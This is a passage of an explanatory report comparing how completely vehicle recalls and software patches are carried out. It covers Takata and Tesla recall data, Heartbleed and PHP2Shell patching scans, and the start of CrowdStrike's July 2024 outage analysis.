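| Convenience | Distance, waiting and losing the use of the car discourage owners | Moving the owner |
| Perceived risk | Owners respond more when the defect seems dangerous | Moving the owner |
| Awareness | Owners who never receive a notice cannot respond to it | Finding the owner |
| Parts | Dealers cannot finish the repair without them | Supplying the remedy |
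| Vehicle age | Older cars have less accurate owner records and fewer ties to dealers | Both finding and moving |

Age predicts completion rates better than any other factor, but it doesn't explain much by itself. A fifteen-year-old car may go unrepaired because its third owner is missing from the records, or because that owner can't go a day without it. These explanations call for different responses, but repair rates by age don't show which one applies. GAO's review doesn't show how much each factor matters either, because it collected opinions and earlier findings rather than measuring the effects together.

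In 2018 the independent monitor of the Takata recalls found that 40% of vehicle owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not responding, and a 2024 survey by the advisory firm Stout found about the same. Only half of the people in the monitor's survey were willing to travel up to ten miles for a repair, and 41% said that a free loan car would make them more likely to go. These answers may not be fully reliable, since inconvenience may be easier to admit than indifference, but carmakers' experience also suggests that convenience matters. One carmaker told GAO that a mobile repair team, which goes to the customer, completed 31% of its monthly repairs.

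NHTSA's research in 2019 used five focus groups, with 189 participants representing the general population, people who had experienced a Takata recall, and Hispanic people. Participants cited the risk, lack of awareness and inconvenience, as GAO's interviewees later did, but they also worried that dealers would try to sell them other work. Some, especially Hispanic participants, mistakenly believed that they would have to pay for the repair. The groups averaged 38 people, compared with about eight in GAO's earlier research, so participants probably had less chance to explain themselves. Focus groups can reveal such reasons, but they can't show how common those reasons are among millions of owners.

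The same research found that only 18% of the people surveyed had ever used NHTSA's website to check for recalls, so most owners will not see a notice they have to look up themselves.

Recall letters can also reach owners without informing them. The Takata monitor interviewed owners who had received several notices and often could not remember any. Many who knew about the recall misunderstood the danger, thinking that the airbag might only fail to inflate or that a seat belt would keep them safe. Others took the letters for a scam or a sales pitch. The monitor recommended using words such as "kill" and "explode" instead of "defective", and including a picture of the owner's model to distinguish the letter from junk mail.

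### The evidence on direct notice

For household goods, the CPSC lets a firm issue a "recall alert" instead of a press release if it can contact all or virtually all buyers directly, by email, post or telephone. At the 2017 workshop, Carol Cave reported a consumer correction rate of about 50% for these recalls. The rate for recalls announced through a press release was 6%. Publicity is unlikely to explain the higher rate, because an alert gets less of it than a press release.

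The comparison was not an experiment, however, and firms with a complete list of their customers tend to sell different products from firms without one. Users of the recalled emergency alarms, for example, had an obvious reason to respond. Another workshop participant, Walt Sanders, described an earlier recall of $8,000 bicycle frames in which the maker had a list of all 425 buyers. Since response rises with price, part of the gap is probably due to what people had bought rather than how they learned of the recall.

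Another flaw may make direct notice look less effective than it is. Firms that issue a press release are also supposed to contact any customers they can identify, so the 6% includes some people who received a direct message. The comparison is therefore between contacting nearly everyone directly and contacting only some people directly.

If the buyers were equally willing to respond, and half of those who heard about a recall acted on it, a 6% response to press releases would imply that only 12% heard. Most of the poor response would then be due to failing to reach people. But even when the address lists were complete, half of the buyers did not have the product corrected, although some of them will have thrown it away.

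CPSC staff have drawn a firmer conclusion from these data. Williams wrote in 2018 that direct-notice recalls "have proven to be the most effective", and the agency has since called direct notice "by far the most effective means" of getting a response, according to 6abc's *Nonprofit dedicated to protecting children releases report on recall effectiveness*. It seems very likely that direct notice gets more responses than other methods, but how many more is much less certain.

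Carmakers already have to write to registered owners, so the question is whether a different message or sender would get more cars repaired. In 2019 several state motor-vehicle offices sent letters with their own logos to about 4.6 million owners of cars covered by the Takata recalls. NHTSA reports that such campaigns produce two to three times the repair rate of makers' notices alone. In Virginia, toll-road officials emailed about 37,000 account holders, and completion rates were eight to ten times those of other methods. One carmaker sent notices jointly with an insurer, and its completion rate was 350% higher than usual.

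These multiples are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If 1% of owners respond to an ordinary mailing, a tenfold improvement still leaves 90% of the cars unrepaired. The new senders also had better contact details than the carmaker, and owners trusted them more, so it is unclear from the results whether the campaigns found more owners or persuaded more of those the carmaker had already found.

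In a larger programme funded by federal grants, Maryland, California, Texas and Ohio notified vehicle owners about 9.5 million open recalls. Dealers completed nearly two million of those repairs, or about 21%, while the programme was running. Some of the owners would have gone to a dealer anyway, but this programme also lacked a comparison group, so it is not possible to tell how many.

A randomised trial could answer the question. A carmaker with 100,000 unrepaired cars could send a new letter to a random half of the owners and the usual letter to the rest. Dealers already report repairs by vehicle, so the carmaker would only need to compare the two groups' repair rates a few months later. To separate the effect of finding owners from the effect of persuading them, it could use the same addresses for both groups and change only the sender's name. Such trials appear to be rare. NHTSA acknowledges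 that recalls lack the peer-reviewed research available on seat-belt use, health screening and quitting smoking, and that its own recommendations rest largely on the Takata campaigns.

### How much is a failure to find the owner?

The available figures allow a rough estimate of why older cars go unrepaired after a recall. Suppose that dealers have repaired 60 of every 100 recalled cars, and that 45% of the remaining 40 owners are not receiving notices, as the Takata carmaker suspected of its own customers. The maker would then have failed to reach 18 owners and reached 22 who did not get the repair. The split would differ between recalls, and some of the 22 will have thrown the letter away unread, but it suggests that neither better records nor better persuasion would be enough alone.

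Car auctions nearly remove two obstacles to recall repairs, because the car's location is known and no driver has to give it up for the day. When one carmaker worked with an auction house in 2018, they repaired about 90% of the cars with open recalls that passed through it. Australia still had to find owners, but it gave them a much stronger reason to act by temporarily refusing to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags. NHTSA credits this with a completion rate of 99.9%. A registration ban also helps find owners, since those who want to keep driving legally have to contact the authorities.

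Some new cars can display a recall notice on the dashboard screen. In a typical system, the message appears when the driver starts the car and returns every seven days until the driver dismisses it. If the car is still unrepaired after 90 days, the cycle starts again. The message stays with the car when it changes owners, so the maker doesn't need the new owner's address. The driver still has to visit a dealer, unless the maker can send the repair to the car remotely.

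## Repair records of cars recalled by remote software update

When a maker fixes a defect with an over-the-air update, the car downloads the new software over Wi-Fi or a mobile network and installs it while parked, usually at a time the owner chooses. The repair still counts as a recall because the legal duties depend on the defect, not on how the maker fixes it. GAO explains that a maker has five working days to notify NHTSA of a safety defect. It must also send owners the usual letters, even if their cars have already downloaded the remedy. US law also bans selling new cars, or renting out any car, with an unrepaired recall. According to NHTSA, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed a recall on 10 December 2025 for a software fault that it had reported fixing on every affected vehicle by 17 November.

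Carmakers also send safety-related updates without a recall. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of a Tesla feature for moving the car remotely, after Tesla sent updates that made the feature better at detecting obstacles and blocked cameras. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency considered the incidents too rare and too minor for further action. Since there was no recall, Tesla did not have to file quarterly repair reports, and the public cannot look up how many cars installed those updates.

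### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Recall 23V838, one of the largest over-the-air recalls, covers 2,031,220 Tesla cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. More than two years later, the agency told Tesla that the system might not do enough to prevent driver misuse.

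Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but decided on 5 December 2023 to hold a recall to resolve the investigation, according to its defect filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). Two days later it began installing the new software in cars on the production line. It filed the recall on 12 December, the fifth working day after its decision, and planned to start sending the update to some cars at about the same time and to others later. Tesla scheduled the owners' letters for 10 February 2024, so many owners will have had the fix before the letter arrived.

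NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives the number of cars Tesla had remedied by the end of each quarter:

| Quarter | Cars remedied | Share of recalled cars | Cars left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| 2024, second | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| 2024, third | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| 2024, fourth | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| 2025, first | 1,998,849 | 98.4% | 32,371 |
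| 2025, second | 2,002,587 | 98.6% | 28,633 |
| 2025, third | 2,005,634 | 98.7% | 25,586 |
| 2025, fourth | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

By the fifth report, 98.4% of the recalled Teslas had received the remedy, compared with 61% of vehicles at the same stage in NHTSA's thirteen-year study of light vehicles. At 61%, about 792,000 of the Teslas would still have lacked the remedy, rather than 32,000. The difference may be partly because most Teslas are fairly new, and newer cars have higher repair rates. But few workshop recalls of any kind come near 98%.

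Repairs proceeded at almost the same pace in a second Tesla recall, which covered 1,849,638 cars whose software might fail to detect an unlatched bonnet. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) gives the completion rate as 89.9% in the first report and 99.3% by mid-2026.

The quarterly figures don't show why a tenth of the cars in the Autopilot recall still lacked the update at the end of March 2024. Some owners may have put off installing it, and Tesla may not yet have sent it to others. NHTSA later asked Tesla for the date it sent the update to each car and the date the car installed it. With those dates, the agency could separate the manufacturer's delay from the owner's, which is rarely possible when owners are notified by letter.

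It is also unclear why roughly 24,000 cars still lacked the fix at the end of 2025. Tesla reported no cars as unreachable and none as scrapped, stolen or exported. It is hard to believe that none of two million cars, the oldest built in 2012, had been scrapped, stolen or exported. Some of the 24,000 are probably wrecks or have left the country, and subtracting them would bring the completion rate even closer to 100%. Others may be in storage, have no working data connection or belong to owners who keep postponing the update. Tesla was still reaching some cars two years after it released the fix, adding 1,858 to the remedied total in the last quarter of 2025.

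If installations proceeded steadily within each quarter, the cars still without the update spent a total of about 1.2 million car-months on the old software between the end of March 2024 and the end of 2025. Starting the update one month later would have added more, about 2 million car-months. NHTSA's investigation had already lasted 28 months when Tesla filed the recall, so most of the time that drivers spent with the old software came before the update was available.

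### Whether the update worked

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes, none with a recorded injury, and preliminary tests of updated cars. The earlier investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

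NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter asking Tesla for data, describes 20 cars that crashed with the recall's software update already installed. Nine hit a vehicle, object or person in their path, and six lost grip on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering by moving the steering wheel, while the cruise control kept the car at speed.

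One of the five parts of the remedy addressed that last type of crash. Tesla added a setting that lets drivers turn on Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, moving the wheel cancels both the steering and the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realise that Autopilot is off. But Tesla left the setting off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and they could switch it off even while driving. The 98.8% includes any car whose owner never turned the setting on.

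Another part of the remedy suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated inattention. Tesla also made the alerts larger on some models and added checks just after Autopilot engages and near traffic lights or signs on ordinary roads. When NHTSA's engineers obscured the cabin camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in how the warnings began. The test did not show whether the warnings improved when the camera had a clear view of the driver. NHTSA also noted that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the checks that follow engagement. A software remedy, unlike a new airbag inflator, can be changed after it is installed.

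Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The optional setting supports his criticism, though Tesla may have worried about changing a familiar control without the driver's consent. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had made the setting optional and how many drivers had turned it on.

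Twenty crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash of the kinds NHTSA had investigated, but it may still have had some effect. Measuring that effect would require the crash rate per mile before and after the update. NHTSA also requested the mileage for both periods, including separate weekly figures for cars with and without the remedy. No document closing the query appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is probably still open more than two and a half years after it began.

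The Waymo recall is a starker example because installation was complete. The fault could make a driverless taxi pass a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into the remedy after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened after the date on which Waymo said every vehicle had the update. Many failures of the kind the recall was meant to end therefore occurred despite a completion rate of 100%. This doesn't show that the update made the fault worse, because a longer period of observation or more taxis on the road could partly explain why most incidents came after it.

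Remedies that mechanics install can fail as well. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a query into a Ford recall after five owners complained that their rear-view cameras still froze, although dealers were supposed to have fixed the problem with new software. Another query that month concerned reports of failed repairs to loose hardware in bus and truck battery packs. Failed remedies are easier to detect in over-the-air recalls because so few cars remain unrepaired. If accidents continue when 40% of owners have not visited a dealer, the cars involved may be the unrepaired ones, but that is much less likely when 98% of cars have the fix.

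Some recalls satisfy the regulator. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into heavy or failing steering in Teslas, citing the company's recall (Quartz, 2026).

### Defects that software can and cannot fix

Over-the-air repair is common but still covers a minority of recalled vehicles. The annual figures from NHTSA (2026) allow a comparison with all vehicle recalls:

| Year | Vehicles in recalls with an over-the-air remedy | All recalled vehicles | Share |
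|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.0 million | 28.9 million | 7% |
| 2022 | 5.2 million | 31.0 million | 17% |
| 2023 | 2.7 million | 34.8 million | 8% |
| 2024 | 6.8 million | 29.4 million | 23% |
| 2025 | 4.4 million | 29.3 million | 15% |

Over the five years, the share was about 14%. The share of vehicles that makers could repair remotely is probably lower, because NHTSA includes recalls with only a partial over-the-air remedy. A few large recalls also cause big swings from year to year. Tesla accounted for 5.1 million of the 6.8 million vehicles in 2024 but only 0.7 million of the 4.4 million in 2025, when Ford had 2.4 million. Other makers may not match the high completion rates in Tesla's two recalls, because their cars may connect less reliably or their owners may be less used to updates.

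Most of the remaining recalls need someone to inspect, tighten or replace a part. A software update cannot remove the degraded propellant from a Takata inflator, for example. Even Tesla had to have its service centres check certain Model 3 and Model Y cars, which it recalled in 2025 because their seat-back bolts might be loose, according to DealerRater's *Find Existing Tesla Model 3 Car Recalls*.

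Software can sometimes reduce the strain on a faulty part without repairing it. A petition that NHTSA was considering in late 2026 alleges that a Ford truck engine gets too little oil when idling, which wears out its internal parts. According to the petitioner, Ford knew the cause and released an update that raised the idling speed, but did not recall the trucks. If the allegation is correct, the update may slow the wear, but engines that are already worn will still need new parts.

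Software can also disable a product that it cannot repair. In 2016 Samsung recalled about 1.9 million Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States because their batteries could overheat and catch fire. Owners could exchange the phone or get a refund, and by 9 December Samsung said that they had returned more than 93% of the phones. It then announced an update that would stop the remaining phones, fewer than 135,000, from charging. The mobile network Verizon at first refused to distribute the update, arguing that customers travelling over the holidays might be unable to call for help in an emergency, but later sent it. A phone that cannot charge poses little fire risk, but the update also took away the use of the phone from owners who had not agreed to return it.

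### The Jeep update of October 2025

In October 2025 FCA US, the American subsidiary of the carmaker Stellantis, sent Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids a remote software update that introduced a defect. The company explained in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, that the update could disrupt communication between the module that handles the car's wireless connection and the processor that controls the hybrid system. The processor could then reset, which could cause a sudden loss of drive power while the car was being driven.

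FCA US reported the defect to the regulator on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025). KTVU's *Chrysler recalls over 24,000 Jeeps due to possible loss of drive power* (2025) reported that the recall covered 24,238 vehicles. The company believed that all of them had the fault.

The remote connection also helped FCA US limit the danger. WardsAuto reported that the company sent a temporary fix through the vehicles' back-end systems while it worked on a permanent one. The company planned to start telling owners about the final remedy on 25 November, but in February 2026, four months after the recall began, NHTSA still listed the recall as having no remedy available.

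## Internet scans that show how fast installed software is patched

Carmakers can count remote repairs because connected cars report back to them. Nobody keeps such a count for the world's web servers, whose operators can install or ignore a patch without telling anyone. But a public web server has to respond to any computer that contacts it, so researchers can use the responses to estimate how many operators have patched.

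### Measuring patches from outside

A scanner is a program that contacts many internet addresses and records the replies. Repeated scans show how the number of vulnerable servers changes. For example, Kudelski Security's *heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) describes the company's scans of the whole public internet over IPv4, the standard address system, on four consecutive days.

The simplest check is to read the version string, the software name and version number that many servers include in their replies. The scanning company Censys does this for PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. If a scan finds a service on an affected version, Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* counts it as patched on the day a later scan first finds it on a fixed one. The operator could have installed the patch at any time between the two scans.

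A program's version number does not always show whether it has been patched. Suppliers of the Linux operating system often add a security fix to an old version of a program without changing its number. According to *PHP2Shell*, by the developer sonic0002 (2026), a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still reports PHP 8.3.6, although PHP's own fixed release is 8.3.36. A scanner that relied on the number would wrongly classify that server as vulnerable.

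Researchers can avoid this problem by using a harmless test for the flaw. The scanner sends a request that a patched server ignores and a vulnerable one answers, without taking any private data. Only some flaws can be tested this way.

Update telemetry, in which installed software sends its version number to its maker, also covers machines that no outsider can reach. But it leaves out machines that are offline or have reporting switched off, and the maker decides which of the data to publish.

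Scans from outside miss everything behind a firewall, and some operators block the scanner itself. Errata Security's *300k servers vulnerable to Heartbleed one month later* (2014) reports that the number of vulnerable servers fell from 600,000 to 318,239 in a month. But the scanner also reached fewer encrypted servers, 22 million instead of 28 million. If the six million servers it no longer reached were vulnerable at the same rate as the rest, about 405,000 vulnerable servers remained, and the true fall was about a third rather than nearly half.

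A scan's results also depend on its list of targets. CERT.at's *Heartbleed* (2017) explains that Austria's computer emergency team scans a list of Austrian domain names, while the search engine Shodan scans IP addresses. A scan by domain name leaves out printers and cameras that have no domain name, and a scan by address can miss some of the websites that share one address. Neither method can distinguish a retired server from one that is offline for a day and will come back unpatched.

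### Heartbleed

The classic measurement of patching concerns Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free code library that many servers use to encrypt connections. OpenSSL let a computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message, which the other sent back. The sender also stated the message's length, and vulnerable versions did not check that this length was correct. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys.

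The OpenSSL project published the Heartbleed flaw and its patch on 7 April 2014. Two days later, for *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues began testing the million most popular websites and, every eight hours, a random 1% of all public addresses. Their test message was empty and gave its length as zero. Patched servers discarded it, while vulnerable ones replied with meaningless padding. A bug made the scanner report between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers as safe, but the error was spread evenly across addresses, so it probably affected the estimated share of vulnerable servers more than the trend over time.

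| Share of encrypted (HTTPS) sites or servers still vulnerable | 9 April | 4 June |
|---|---|---|
| Million most popular websites | 11.5% | 3.1% |
| All public addresses | 6.0% | 1.9% |

Most of this improvement came in the first two weeks or so, and the vulnerable share barely moved between 26 April and 4 June. Kudelski's scans on 10 April also found a starting level of 6.0%, or 1.76 million vulnerable servers among 29.6 million. Errata's first scan found only about a third as many vulnerable servers, so its figures are a better guide to the trend than to the total.

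The most popular sites were patched much faster. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were 22 hours after the announcement. Across the top million, Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of encrypted sites were vulnerable at first, so between half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites had been patched before the first scan. By June, operators had patched 73% of the sites that were vulnerable at the first scan, but about 87% to 94% of those vulnerable at the start. A study that begins two days late misses the operators who patch fastest, so it makes patching look slower than it was.

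Over 24 hours on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because several hosting companies patched many of their machines. Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud companies, had contained more than half of the vulnerable servers. Patching can therefore depend on a few companies, even though millions of people and organisations own the websites.

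Besides installing the patch, operators needed a new private encryption key and a new certificate, the file that proves a site's identity, because an attacker might already have copied the old key. Among popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% installed the patch within a month but only 10% replaced the certificate. Of the sites that replaced it, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. A scan that checked only for the flaw would count all the patched sites as fixed.

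### Speed and ceiling

A patching curve shows what share of the vulnerable machines has received the fix by each day. It can be described by its *ceiling*, the share that will ever receive the fix, and its speed, often given as a *half-life*, the time in which half of the machines still waiting for the fix receive it. If the speed is constant, the share patched after t days is:

Share patched = ceiling × (1 − 2^(−t ÷ half-life))

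Kudelski's counts give a half-life directly if the ceiling is provisionally set at 100%. The number of vulnerable servers fell from 1,762,470 to 1,465,879 in three days, so 83.2% remained. At that rate, half would remain after about 11 days. But the rate was not constant:

| Date (April 2014) | Vulnerable servers | Fall since previous day | Half-life at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,762,470 | | |
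| 11 | 1,598,619 | 9.3% | 7 days |
| 12 | 1,501,848 | 6.1% | 11 days |
| 13 | 1,465,879 | 2.4% | 29 days |

The last two scans fell on a weekend, which probably accounts for some of the slowdown. Even so, the longer record confirms that the early rate of patching is a poor guide to how many servers stay vulnerable. If the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers had kept halving every 11 days, it would have fallen from 6.0% on 9 April to about 0.2% on 4 June, but it was still 1.9%.

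Progress then almost stopped. Constantin reported in *Despite patching efforts 300K servers are still vulnerable to Heartbleed* (2014) that operators had secured only about 9,000 more servers in the second month, compared with almost 300,000 in the first. If operators kept securing the same share of vulnerable servers each month, half of the remaining 318,000 would still be vulnerable after about two years.

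The median time to patch does not reflect this tail. Suppose that 70 of 100 servers get the patch with a half-life of one week and the other 30 never do. The median is 13 days, and it would be the same if those 30 took a year. Over that year, the 70 patched servers are vulnerable for a total of about 700 days and the other 30 for 10,950, which is 94% of the total exposure. Patching just three of those 30 as quickly as the 70 would cut total exposure by 9%, compared with 3% from halving the half-life.

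Every vulnerable day counts equally in this comparison, but some are probably more dangerous than others. Attackers may strike valuable sites first, and a later patch does not undo a theft. A bank should therefore care most about how quickly patches are installed, while someone trying to reduce the total number of machines open to attack should care most about the ceiling on how many are ever patched.

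### Why patches wait

Browsers such as Chrome download updates in the background and usually need only a restart, so few users have to decide anything. Phones vary more, because some makers send updates for years and others stop early. Automatic updates can increase the share of devices that get patched only while someone still produces updates for them. Heartbleed affected only one version of Google's Android phone software, 4.1.1. A third of Android devices ran some version of 4.1 at the time, according to Durumeric and colleagues, but nobody knew how many ran 4.1.1.

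An administrator usually has to install a server's patches, and may first test them or wait for a scheduled outage. A running program also keeps using the old code in memory until someone restarts it. These can explain delays of days or weeks, but not why a machine is still vulnerable after two years.

Embedded devices, such as printers, security cameras and network storage boxes, made up 56% of the vulnerable machines that Durumeric and colleagues found on 24 April 2014. Their owners probably had no way to patch many of them, because the maker had built OpenSSL into the product and had to prepare an update before owners could install the fix. If the maker had gone out of business or dropped the model, the device would stay vulnerable until someone threw it away.

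Other servers stayed vulnerable because their operators had overlooked them. Durumeric and colleagues tested whether a direct warning would help. They identified about 4,600 contacts responsible for vulnerable machines other than embedded devices, and randomly assigned them to receive an email on 28 April or 7 May that listed those machines. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the group still waiting. After the second group was warned, both groups levelled off at about 57%.

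Vehicle recalls lack a randomised trial like this one, which found a smaller improvement than the two- to tenfold improvements reported for some recall mailings. A follow-up survey suggests why the warnings worked. All seventeen operators who answered already knew about Heartbleed and had taken some action. Their most common explanations for the machines still unpatched were that their own scans had missed them or that they did not control them. The sample is small and probably conscientious, but for these operators the useful part of the email was the list of machines, which general publicity about the flaw could not have provided.

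### The race between patch and attack

Publishing a patch can make unpatched servers more likely to be attacked, whereas a recall letter doesn't make an airbag more likely to burst. When the source code is public, anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. The Heartbleed patch, for example, added a check on message length, so anyone reading it could immediately see that the old version lacked one. With closed software, attackers have to compare the compiled programs, which is harder but often possible.

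Durumeric and colleagues looked for attacks in stored network traffic, mostly from research institutions. They found none before the announcement, though the recordings did not cover every period. The first attempt came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By the end of April, they had seen attempts from 692 sources, some of which were just services that let people test a site.

A software project can reduce attackers' head start by secretly warning major operators before it publishes a patch, but each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. Google, whose employee had found Heartbleed, patched its own servers on 21 March, and the network company Cloudflare patched its servers ten days later. The makers of several operating systems, including Ubuntu, learned of Heartbleed only when the public did. Their users had to wait for a packaged update while attackers could already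 read the patch.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). In October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw arises when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP can then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. The developer Deniz (2026) writes in *php2shell* that the other flaw can make PHP use memory left over from an earlier request.

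The developers had known of the first problem since a security audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that they knew of no way to exploit it and feared that a fix would break existing software, so work repeatedly stalled. Then researchers at the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks. Operators therefore had no patch to install for two years after the flaw was discovered, and a patching curve that starts at the patch's release omits those years.

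The secret got out before the patch was ready:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | A report of the flaws leaks; PHP announces an emergency release |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fixed versions |
| 23 October | A third flaw becomes public |
| 26 October | Researchers confirm successful attacks on decoy servers |

The date of the first attempt, reported in InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), suggests that someone outside the repair effort knew about the flaws before the leak. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's decoys received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that large-scale activity began shortly after the release.

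Many operators took their websites offline before the patch was available. Deniz writes that the official advice was to keep sites down until it arrived, and Greig reports that companies and governments took down hundreds on 21 October. Car owners can also stop driving a recalled car, but a website can be back within hours. A scan that day could have wrongly counted offline sites as patched.

How quickly operators could patch depended partly on their records. Deniz's team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours because it already had a list of which version each server ran, and tools to update the servers automatically. Others spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ.

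Many servers had no official release to install. PHP released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 it published only source code that operators or their suppliers had to build into a working program. The security company Mallory found that about three in four PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older (Cran, 2026, *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*). An earlier edition of the count was too low because of how Shodan matches version numbers. Services that disclose their version may be worse maintained than others, and some will have received a fix from a Linux supplier, so three quarters is not an estimate of the share that will never be patched. But it suggests that the maximum share patched will be low unless many operators move to a newer version, which can require changes to the website itself.

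The security analyst Sanabria pointed out in late October that PHP is also built into old routers, storage devices and office appliances. He considered these low-risk as long as they are not exposed to untrusted networks, and advised operators to patch public websites first.

The mass break-ins that people feared had not happened by late October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that decoys and other sensors run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, documented 35 successful attacks, but these were on decoys set up to make the attack easy. There were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, and the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking a government break-in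 to PHP2Shell.

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins could mean operators patched or closed their sites in time, or that the flaws were hard to exploit. Mallory's figures make the second explanation more likely. If most visible PHP services ran versions with no official release, fast patching alone could hardly have protected them. Sanabria also thought the world had been lucky, because the flaws were tricky to exploit and the attack code in circulation did not seem to work.

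That luck may not last, because the security company Trail of Bits has an unreleased attack that its chief executive says works on standard server configurations, according to SC Media UK. Operators who closed their sites on 21 October could not have known how difficult the attack would be. Their caution looks reasonable for a site that could be offline for a day without serious harm, but it would be harder to justify for one that people rely on in an emergency.

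The patch of 21 October did not fix a third flaw, which became public two days later and was still awaiting a fix on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Deniz's team had meanwhile followed PHP's advice to switch off the upload-progress feature, which contains the flaw. On 23 November Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that opened a similar route into the server. By then, a scan that still counted the October versions as fixed would have overstated how many servers were safe.

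## Post-mortems of the CrowdStrike outage and other faulty updates

Automatic updates shorten the time in which attackers can use a known flaw, because no administrator has to decide whether to install the patch. But they can also install a faulty update on every machine before anyone outside the supplier has run it. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent such an update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Microsoft published that estimate the next day and put it at less than 1% of all Windows machines. But these machines were unusually important. *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), an analysis by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, reports that CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

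CrowdStrike published two post-mortems, the *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) five days after the outage and the *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) on 6 August. The company had an obvious interest in how the outage was explained, but the second document includes the memory record of a crashed machine, and Microsoft had already examined such records and traced the crash to the same CrowdStrike driver.

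### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to detect attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. From there it can monitor every program start and file change, and stop a malicious program before it does anything. It also loads early in the start-up process so that malware cannot load first. But errors in the kernel are much more serious, because Windows stops the whole machine if a kernel driver tries to read memory it should not, whereas it closes only the program at fault if an ordinary program does so.

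CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code from time to time and, between releases, sends out "Rapid Response Content", small files of rules describing what an attack looks like. The company stresses that these files are configuration data, not code. It tested and released them on that basis, but the distinction did little to protect customers' machines, because the kernel driver reads the data and acts on it. Microsoft's certification tests each new sensor version with the rule files that exist at the time, but does not cover files sent out later.

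The fault began with sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024. That version added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, the channels Windows programs use to pass data to one another. A template is a set of fixed fields that CrowdStrike's analysts fill in to write a rule. The file defining this template gave it 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

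Nobody noticed the missing value for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the value. All 12 automated test cases used one. The first rules CrowdStrike sent to customers, one in March and three in April, also used one and worked as intended.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules based on the template, one of which specified an actual pattern for field 21. A program called the Content Validator had compared both rules with the definition file, which listed 21 fields, and approved them for release.

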